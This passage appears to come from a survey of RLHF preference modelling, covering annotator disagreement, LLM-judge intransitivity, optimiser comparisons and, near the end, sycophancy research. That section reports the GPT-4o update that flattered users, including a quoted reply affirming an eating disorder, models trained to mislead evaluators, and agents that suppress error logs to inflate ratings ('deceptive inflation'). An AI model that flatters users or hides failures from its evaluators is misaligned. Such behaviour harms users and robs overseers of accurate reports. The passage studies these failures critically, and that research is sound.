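InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, more than the designers did, but developers had selected and instructed them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose among four answers. For most prompts, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of one of two scales of values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

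In every country the average preference was close to balanced, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. Chance accounts for part of this spread. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two scales, or about seven per scale if they were split evenly. If scores run from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three hand-written answers would score at most 0.36 or at least 0.64 about half the time. The team's later dataset, Community Alignment, allows a better test because at least ten people judged the same answers for more than 2,500 of its prompts.

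The team's most important finding for RLHF is that the answers developers show to labellers can leave out what many people prefer. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and they covered only 41% of participants' preferences. A set of four answers sampled from a typical model included a traditional one just 15% of the time. A labeller who wants a religious reply to a message about grief can't express that by choosing between two secular ones. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

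This affects even PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 to study disagreement. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated their answers. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods, including DPO, could not learn preferences on either scale of values from PRISM, because the models' answers were too similar. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so the dataset seldom includes two people's ratings of the same answers.

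Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 study by a company that recruits people for research, seems to point the other way. More than 23,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States talked to pairs of anonymous models about topics of their choice and picked a winner, for a total of about 50,000 comparisons. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. Features of the conversation predicted the winner 66% of the time, and adding a person's own past reasoning changed that by about one percentage point. Using statistical models to look for hidden types of rater didn't help either.

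Prolific concludes that when people pick a winner, they mostly agree on which answer is better. But participants held their own conversations, so two people rarely if ever judged the same pair of answers. And if current models give similar answers, as Zhang and colleagues found, a typical pair may give people with different values little to disagree about. The two studies are therefore compatible, since people may largely agree on which of two ordinary answers is more useful but disagree when the answers express different values.

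People in the HUMAINE study differed in how they decided. In about 42% of comparisons, the chosen model won on nearly every dimension, such as task performance or communication style. In 41% it won on some dimensions and tied on the rest, and in 17% it lost on at least one. People who judged in one of these ways were 2.7 times as likely as chance to do so again. A reward model is trained only on which model won, so it gets no information about these differences.

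### Asking again, and asking differently

Researchers need to ask the same people the same question twice to tell lasting disagreement from noise. Prolific has not yet done this, and says that the 34% of choices it could not predict might reflect real preferences that its models missed or people changing their minds. Until someone runs this test, nobody can say how much of the disagreement in preference data a personal reward model could explain.

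The preferences people report can depend on how the question is asked. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2024), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both ratings of single answers and comparisons of pairs. The preferences implied by the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. The figure can exceed 50% because ties are possible, and people often give two answers the same rating but choose one when they see them together. In those cases, a forced choice may record a preference that the person barely has.

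People use rating scales differently. TASTE's designers also marked images for elements that did not fit the prompt, and the share called "major" errors ranged from 3% to 26% across designers. They agreed slightly less on these marks than on rankings. These differences are a problem for methods such as KTO that pool approvals from many people.

### Cycles that do not come from people

Many developers now use language models in place of human labellers, and these judges can cycle too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models to compare answers from sets of three chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were nontransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, and this happened most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were nontransitive on 21% to 23%. A judge that flipped a coin for each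 pair would cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably failing to tell the answers apart. Some of the cycling occurred because the judges tended to favour an answer for its position. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged over all instructions, no cycles between chatbots remained.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found cycles on 7.6% of samples with a large Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with a small one. They also tested whether the order of two answers depended on the third answer ranked with them. When they replaced answer C with D, the order of A and B reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the position of the changed answer. In a third test, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complicated or more flattering, without changing its content. The judges then reversed about 35% of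 their pairwise choices, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately. All these judges are well behind current models, and since the stronger judges produced fewer cycles, the rates may be lower today. The rates also describe the judgements of language models, not human preferences.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests its preference embeddings on artificial datasets that contain cycles, built by switching criteria between comparisons. Answer A beats B on following instructions, B beats C on honesty, and C beats A on helpfulness. The embedding model learned these cycles, which a Bradley–Terry model could not. This doesn't show that people's preferences cycle, because the comparisons came from GPT-4's ratings, not from human choices. The cycles would be realistic if labellers judged each pair by whichever criterion separates the two answers most. HUMAINE's finding that 41% of decisions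 rest on only some of the dimensions makes this plausible, but nobody has checked whether such decisions form cycles.

### Judging decisions by regret

Other experiments question what people compare in the first place. The reward model in the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games assumed that people preferred the clip with the higher total reward. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues challenged this in 2022, in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and so prefer the clip with less regret:

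regret = best total achievable from the start − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses one point per move and gains 50 on arrival. In one clip it moves three squares towards its destination, and in another it moves three squares away. Both clips earn −3, so the older model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 because the van wasted no moves. The second has a regret of 6 because the van made three moves in the wrong direction and needs three more to get back. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people will almost always choose the first clip.

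Knox and colleagues tested both models with a driving game of this kind. They taught crowdworkers the scoring rules and asked them to compare short clips. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model led to better driving. The game was simple and the workers knew the scoring, so the result may not hold for tasks where people are unsure of the best move. Regret is also harder to compute, because it requires knowing how well the best policy would do.

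Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that calculation. In a standard framework that rewards some randomness in the policy, the advantage of an action (how much it gains or loses compared with the policy's average) equals a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. A clip's regret is therefore determined by how likely the best policy would be to make the same moves. Leaving out discounting of later steps, the loss is

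loss = − average of log σ( α · Σ log π(a|s) over the preferred clip − α · Σ log π(a|s) over the other clip )

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Like DPO, this trains the policy directly on comparisons. Most of the evidence for it comes from simulated robot arms, with preference labels that the researchers generated from the regret model itself, so those tests show that the method works if people judge by regret.

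The two models are equivalent for a chatbot's single answers. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the conversation, so the best achievable total is the same for both and cancels out, leaving the difference in reward. The models differ in longer tasks. If labellers compare two unfinished attempts to repair a program, one may have achieved more so far while the other involved better decisions.

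In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people fit the model. They showed participants the quantities that a model assumes people use, trained them to judge by those quantities, or changed the wording of the question. All three methods brought choices closer to the intended model. Showing the quantities requires knowing the true reward, which is possible only in a test task, but any developer can train labellers or change the wording. Data that fit the model more closely may not be better, though, because a labeller who learns to judge by a rule may stop reporting objections that the rule leaves out.

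### Shared reward compared with transitivity

The designers' judgements allow a rough comparison of two assumptions, transitivity and a shared reward. Across the nine criteria there were 84 majority cycles among 720 prompts. With four images, reversing one majority is always enough to turn a cycle into a consistent ranking, so forcing a ranking on every prompt would mean reversing the panel's majority on 84 of 4,320 comparisons, or 2%. A model that predicted every majority correctly would still mispredict 26% of the individual designers' choices. Some of that 26% is noise, but even if only a tenth of it came from lasting differences in taste, assuming a shared reward would cause more errors than assuming transitivity.

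The assumption that everyone shares one reward function therefore holds up worst on present evidence, especially when answers express different values. Individuals can have cyclic preferences, but the clearest cases come from gambles that researchers designed to produce them. In groups, cycles are less common than they would be if people ranked options at random. Nash learning, which allows for cycles, therefore addresses the smaller of the two problems.

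## Training experiments that compare the methods

If people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a method that drops it should produce a better language model. This is hard to test because a new method often comes with a different optimiser, different data or more careful tuning, and any of these could explain an improvement.

### PPO against DPO

The best-known comparisons from 2024 mainly tested the optimiser, since PPO-based RLHF and DPO both keep the Bradley–Terry model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared them by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and judged the rest ties. The gap narrowed to 36% against 28% with iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers from the current model, labels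 them with a reward model and trains on them.

PPO's lead was much larger in programming, where the reward came from running the code, so no model of human preferences was needed. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15% of a set of contest problems before PPO training and 22% after it. With iterative DPO, the model solved 3%. With ordinary DPO, it solved none and often wrote meaningless snippets of code.

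Part of DPO's weakness came from its data. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, PPO raised the share of safe answers from 42% to 99.5%, while DPO raised it only to 55%. The researchers suspected that the dataset's answers were too different from what the starting model would write. When they first fine-tuned that model on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 72%, and four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%. The answers from iterative DPO still scored lower than PPO's for helpfulness.

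PPO needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO lowered the share that the 34-billion-parameter model could solve in five attempts from 39% to 18%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised the share to 44%. Iterative DPO scored 34%, so a comparison with only the basic version of PPO would have favored DPO.

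In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the data, the reward model and the algorithm. They started each run from TÜLU 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and averaged the trained model's scores on 11 benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning, coding and safety.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.8 |
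| DPO on the worst of 14 datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best of 14 datasets | 61.0 |
| PPO on the best dataset | 62.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a wider mix of data | 61.6 |

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets and found that PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. PPO was 2.9 points better on coding and 2.3 points better on safety, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. The worst dataset consisted of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and training on it lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The researchers take this as a sign that those volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

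The reward model trained on a wider mix of data scored 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, compared with 61.0 for the original. Yet the policy trained against the new reward model was slightly worse. This is consistent with Lambert's warning that a reward model could get better at predicting choices without leading to a better policy. Using the larger reward model raised accuracy on school maths problems from 53% to 58% but made little difference elsewhere.

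### Simpler reinforcement learning

Other researchers kept the reward model but simplified the optimiser. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. In the leave-one-out version, RLOO, the policy writes k answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

update direction = average over the k answers of ( r(x, y_i) − average reward of the other answers ) · ∇ log π(y_i|x)

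If three answers earn rewards of 5, 3 and 1, RLOO gives them weights of 3, 0 and −3. With two answers, RLOO is the same as pairwise PPO without the probability ratios. It needs no value network or clipping.

*Back to Basics* (2024) reports that REINFORCE-style methods, including RLOO, match or beat PPO in RLHF. It argues that PPO's safeguards were designed for less stable problems than fine-tuning an already capable language model. The finding suggests that much of PPO is unnecessary for RLHF, but RLOO maximises the same reward, so it makes the same assumptions about human preferences.

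Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used RLOO to test a different part of the objective. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the policy's own answers, much as preference matching does to preserve minority views. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − (β / length of y) · log π(y|x)

Dividing by length keeps the policy from getting a larger bonus just by writing more. The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

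At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three models quickly overoptimised, exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower, and never improved on its starting point. The smallest model did improve at a lower rate, but by about as much as it did with no bonus at all. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The experiment is still a reason for caution about preference matching, because the KL penalty not only suppresses minority answers but also keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably.

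Çağatan and Akgün also show that applying DPO's derivation to the entropy objective gives a loss with no reference policy. Dividing each answer's score by its length and requiring a minimum gap between the two answers' scores turns that loss into SimPO, which performs well on fixed datasets. They suggest that the fixed data and the required gap restrain SimPO's policy, and that a policy training on its own new answers lacks these restraints.

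### Changing only the preference model

The most direct test of the Bradley–Terry assumption is in *Preference learning made easy*, which used PPO throughout and varied the source of the preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH and on OpenAssistant, a dataset of ranked answers. For each dataset, they trained an "oracle" model, then used it to relabel every comparison and evaluate the finished policies, so they knew the true preferences exactly. They trained policies against a Bradley–Terry reward model, a preference model that takes both answers as input, or the oracle itself.

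The table shows how often each policy beat its starting point on HH when the goal was to maximise the log-odds of winning, as in RLHF.

| KL weight β | Bradley–Terry reward model | Preference model | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 64% | 42% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 69% | 49% |

The Bradley–Terry model wins by 22 points at β = 0.01 but loses by 15 at β = 1, so the conclusion depends on which β is tested. The comparison somewhat favours Bradley–Terry because its reward can be computed from one answer, while the other two versions used a single randomly drawn rival answer, which adds noise.

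The researchers also tried maximising the plain win rate, as IPO does, and its logarithm, for 72 combinations in all. The best results on HH were 70% with Bradley–Terry, 70% with the preference model and 68% with the true preferences. The corresponding figures on OpenAssistant were 67%, 65% and 67%. The preference model predicted the oracle's choices on HH more accurately than the reward model did (85% against 81%), but this did not produce a better policy, and neither did using the true preferences.

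How far PPO lowered a policy's training loss predicted the policy's win rate (p = 0.00008), whereas the source of the preferences had no detectable effect (p = 0.97). The optimiser was therefore the bottleneck in these runs. A better optimiser or a larger model might reveal differences between preference models that PPO's failures hid.

DPO is easier to optimise but has a related weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that it has limited ability to correct the order of two answers that the reference policy ranks wrongly. A DPO-trained model may therefore fail to learn the comparisons in its training data, even if they fit the Bradley–Terry model.

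A simple baseline puts a win rate of 70% in proportion. Suppose a model writes pairs of answers, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate only the winners. *Preference learning made easy* proves that, if the fit is exact, the new model beats the old one at a rate of

½ + 2 · (variance, across the old model's answers, of each answer's average chance of winning)

When a large number of answers fall into one strict order, the formula gives 67%. The pairs in HH and OpenAssistant did not come from the starting model, so the formula is only a rough guide to that experiment. But it shows that a win rate well above 50% against a starting model is not hard to reach.

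### Nash learning on summaries

The paper that proposed Nash-MD tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. Its preference model predicted 78% of held-out human choices, against 76% for a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. Nash-MD and the RLHF baseline both used simple policy gradient updates instead of PPO, so the experiment changed the preference model and the objective but kept the optimiser largely the same. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, judged the summaries.

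The results depended heavily on how much the reference policy contributed to the rival answers.

| Weight of the reference policy in the rival's answers | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 49% |
| 12.5% | 60% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 37.5% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 62.5% | 44% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 100% (a fixed rival) | 15% |

The best version clearly beat RLHF, since the margin of error on each figure is at most 2.3 points. But the researchers identified it by comparing several versions with the same judge, and the uneven results between 12.5% and 37.5% suggest that luck in training also played a part. They chose RLHF's KL weight from five values but used a single setting for all the Nash methods. The experiment therefore shows little more than that the method works on a language model.

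In the bottom row, the model trained against the fixed reference policy beat that policy 94% of the time but lost to RLHF 85% of the time. The researchers suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy learns to exploit the preference model's errors against one particular opponent. IPO's objective also rates answers by how often they beat a fixed policy, so it may have the same problem.

### Preference embeddings on cyclic and ordinary data

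Zhang and colleagues compared their preference embeddings with Bradley–Terry reward models built on the same language models. On their four artificial cyclic datasets, the embedding model predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. Scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry model could not have done much better.

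Embeddings had a smaller advantage on ordinary data. After training on about 80,000 comparisons, a model based on Gemma with 2 billion parameters scored 82.3% on RewardBench with embeddings and 74.9% with Bradley–Terry. A model based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 91.9% and 90.6%. The embedding scores are the best from four embedding sizes, but every size beat Bradley–Terry on average. RewardBench has only one pair of answers per prompt, so no cycle can occur in the test, and the gain may come from a more flexible model fitting the training data better. That would fit with the stronger language model gaining less.

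Zhang and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against both kinds of preference model, using two self-play methods. GPT-4-turbo compared the results with its own answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. Two sizes of preference model, two training methods and three rounds gave 12 matched comparisons. The policy trained with embeddings had the higher win rate in all 12, but its answers were also longer in all 12. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for length. On that measure, the embedding policy was worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

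In one case, embeddings raised the win rate from 44% to 48%, but they also made answers 20% longer, and the length-adjusted win rate fell from 42% to 38%. The adjustment is a statistical estimate and may penalise answers that are longer because they contain more useful detail. Still, the gain became a loss after adjusting for length, so it is weak evidence that the embeddings captured people's preferences better.

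### Robust RLHF

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the Bradley–Terry model and try to get better results from it when it is wrong. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains a second, more flexible preference model, which can use embeddings. The main model then minimises

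loss on the recorded choices − expected loss on the same pairs + expected loss on new pairs

The second model supplies the probabilities for both expected losses, and the reference policy generates the new pairs. If that policy also generated the recorded answers, the two expected losses cancel on average. With limited data they don't cancel exactly, and the difference corrects for chance variation in the dataset's pairs and labels.

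VRPO reduces random error but not the error caused by using the wrong preference model. Ye and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, VRPO and the ordinary loss lead to the same policy, which falls short of the best one.

VRPO's reported gains on HH are large. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its answers beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, depending on the sampling temperature. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest, possibly because the reference policy was trained only on preferred summaries and so didn't match the policy that wrote the recorded pairs.

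Another test by Ye and colleagues suggests that robustness to a wrong preference model doesn't fully explain VRPO's advantage. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using simulated labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In theory, VRPO should have done about as well as DPO when it used DPO's fitted reward as its second model, but it did better. They suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly. VRPO's advantage on HH may also come partly from easier optimisation or from the additional answers it trains on.

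### Distorted outcome probabilities

Bradley–Terry training can also damage an initially accurate model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. The model reads a description of the scene and gives probabilities for 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching the target or falling off the table. The outcome also depends on friction, delay in the controls and a small error in the stated distance, all of which are hidden from the model. The researchers calculated the true probabilities by simulating all 80 combinations of these hidden factors. On new layouts, the model's estimate of the total chance of a hazard was off by only 2.4 percentage points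 on average.

They then continued training with comparisons from a judge who saw what happened and chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The loss applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the model's own probabilities. Although the judge was always truthful, the probability the model gave to outcomes that never occurred in a scene rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another.

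A simpler case shows why. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. The judge prefers "middle" to "left" whenever the cube went right, and "middle" to "right" whenever it went left, because "middle" is closer to the truth. Every pair of outcomes therefore splits evenly, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives each a probability of one third, even though the true probability of "middle" is zero.

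More data does not fix this, because the distorted probabilities minimize the loss. Shi and colleagues calculated the loss's optimum before training and found that it assigns 38% of the probability to outcomes that never occur. The trained models came close to that figure with anywhere from 64 to 1,024 comparisons per scene. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule reduced it to about 0.5%. Using that loss requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, which nobody knows for human labellers.

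The practical effect depended on how people used the probabilities. The robot was supposed to push only if the predicted chance of a hazard was at most 23%. Bradley–Terry training made it wrongly refuse about 13% of pushes, up from 2%. Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% largely fixed this, but finding the right threshold required knowing the true outcomes. The extra caution even helped when hazards were very harmful and there were few comparisons. When the researchers left out four physically impossible hazards, the model still misplaced nearly 30% of its probability, but its decisions were hardly worse.

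This experiment used one small model with a simulated task and judge. The loss was equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a reference policy that treats all outcomes as equally likely, so an accurate reference policy might have limited the distortion. However, the mathematics doesn't depend on the size of the model, and it applies wherever someone treats Bradley–Terry scores as estimates of how often outcomes occur.

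### Win rates and AI judges

*Preference learning made easy* also defends the win rate as a measure. It proves that any score that reflects both which answers people prefer and how often the model gives each answer must be a win rate, possibly on a transformed scale. The theorem covers only what one can learn from preferences, so it gives no reason not to check separately whether answers are true. It also doesn't specify which rival to use, and that choice can decide the result. In the Nash-MD experiment, RLHF beat the starting model 99% of the time, and the policy trained against a fixed rival beat it 94% of the time. The two look about equally good by that measure, but RLHF won 85% of their direct comparisons.

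Comparing a policy with a single rival is a particularly poor test of Nash learning, which aims for a policy that does well against every rival. The Nash-MD paper compared 14 policies in all pairs, and the best one had a win rate of at least 53% against each of the others. Few other experiments report results for every pair.

Every win rate in these experiments came from an AI judge. The tests of AI judges on altered answers showed that an answer's position, length or confident tone can sway them. A judge may also rely on the assumption being tested. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* scored its HH models with a separate reward model as well as with GPT-4. A reward model gives every answer one number, so it can't detect harm that comes from reducing preferences to one number. Datasets built to contain cycles have the opposite bias, because they guarantee that a Bradley–Terry model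 will fail.

Baselines are also hard to reproduce. Ye and colleagues report that DPO beat its starting model on HH between 81% and 89% of the time. Çağatan and Akgün used different models and could not get DPO to beat its starting model reliably on HH with either the official code or a popular library, and they dropped the dataset from their study. A new method that beats DPO by a wide margin may therefore have beaten a badly trained version of it.

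The most serious gap in these comparisons is that they don't test the assumption that all annotators share one reward, which fared worst in the experiments on people. An AI judge with one set of preferences can't show whether a policy serves some groups at the expense of others. A method that handled disagreement well could even score lower than its rivals, because it would sometimes give answers that don't fit the judge's preferences. Testing the assumption requires people with different values to judge the same answers, with separate results for each group, as Brodkey and colleagues did on a small scale with coffee ratings.

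## Sycophancy and other effects of training on approval

Most of those experiments counted a method as better if a judge preferred its answers more often. This measure works only if people and the AI judges that stand in for them tend to approve of answers that are good for the user. The best-documented failure of this assumption is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

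### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory of users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

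The new version of ChatGPT validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the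 same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get good ratings.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but users have had time by then to find out whether the advice was good.

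The incident shows that users' immediate approval is an unreliable guide to whether a model is fit to release. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no tests of the individual changes, and called its explanation an early assessment. It also provides little evidence about PPO or the Bradley–Terry model. OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used, and users give a thumbs-up to a single answer, so learning from those ratings does not require a model of comparisons.

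### Earlier evidence from raters

Researchers had found signs of this problem 18 months earlier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

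To test whether people's choices encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. They then predicted the labellers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

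A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually outscored the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections overall, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions. This was a severe test, because each persuasive answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up. The workers were also not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so their errors probably reflect difficulty in telling which answer was true more than a preference for flattery.

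During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways. It more often praised arguments the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

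### When evaluators cannot see or check everything

Evaluators who cannot check an answer may reward one that only looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong, so the evaluators made more errors. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often marked the answers as "unsure".

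Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out mathematically what RLHF favours when evaluators see only part of what a model did. They assume evaluators who are otherwise ideal, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Such an evaluator has to judge by what was visible, so the reward that RLHF learns is

learned reward = the evaluator's estimate of the true value, given what the evaluator saw

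Suppose an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. A successful installation is worth 6 and appears in the log. A failure with an error message is worth −2, and a failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, because it is harder to repair. If the installation works half the time, showing errors is worth 2 on average and suppressing them is worth 0.

An empty log is ambiguous, however, because the agent may have skipped the installation, which is worth 0. An evaluator who sees a 10% chance of a hidden failure values an empty log at −0.6. Suppressing errors then appears worth 2.7, more than showing them, so RLHF teaches the agent to suppress them. Showing errors appears better only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above one third.

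Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that scores better by making evaluators overestimate it more. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when evaluators are too suspicious. If they assume that a quiet log means the agent did nothing, the agent scores better by filling the log with unwanted details. The researchers prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, any policy that RLHF wrongly ranks above the best one must show at least one of these two faults.

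More comparisons would not help, because the evaluators would keep misjudging the same things. A developer who knew exactly what evaluators infer from each log could correct for their errors, and in small simulations this correction led to the best policy in three of four cases. In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with more than one reward, and training picked a wrong one. Lang and colleagues note that DPO has the same problem, because it fits the same judgements.

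### Measurements in newer models

Recent studies disagree about whether post-training (the stages after pretraining) makes models more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at stages from pretraining to release.

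The first behaviour is leaning towards a claim the user makes in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model (a model with no post-training) already did this, so the behaviour cannot originate in human feedback. A professor's claim swayed these models more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong.

The second is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained versions abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Naming a wrong alternative had a larger effect. Post-trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time when the user named it in a reply, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

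Preference training did not always increase sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then made them give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, models gave in more often with each stage of training.

Yao and colleagues also show that a model can change its answer less often even when suggestions influence it just as much. If a suggestion lowers the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one by 2, a model whose answer led by 1 will switch, but one whose answer led by 3 will not. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, so the released models resisted more suggestions in the question while giving them as much weight as before. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

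Preference training increased sycophancy in OLMo 3, a newer model family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions that every tested model answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections. The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. A later stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the rate about the same.

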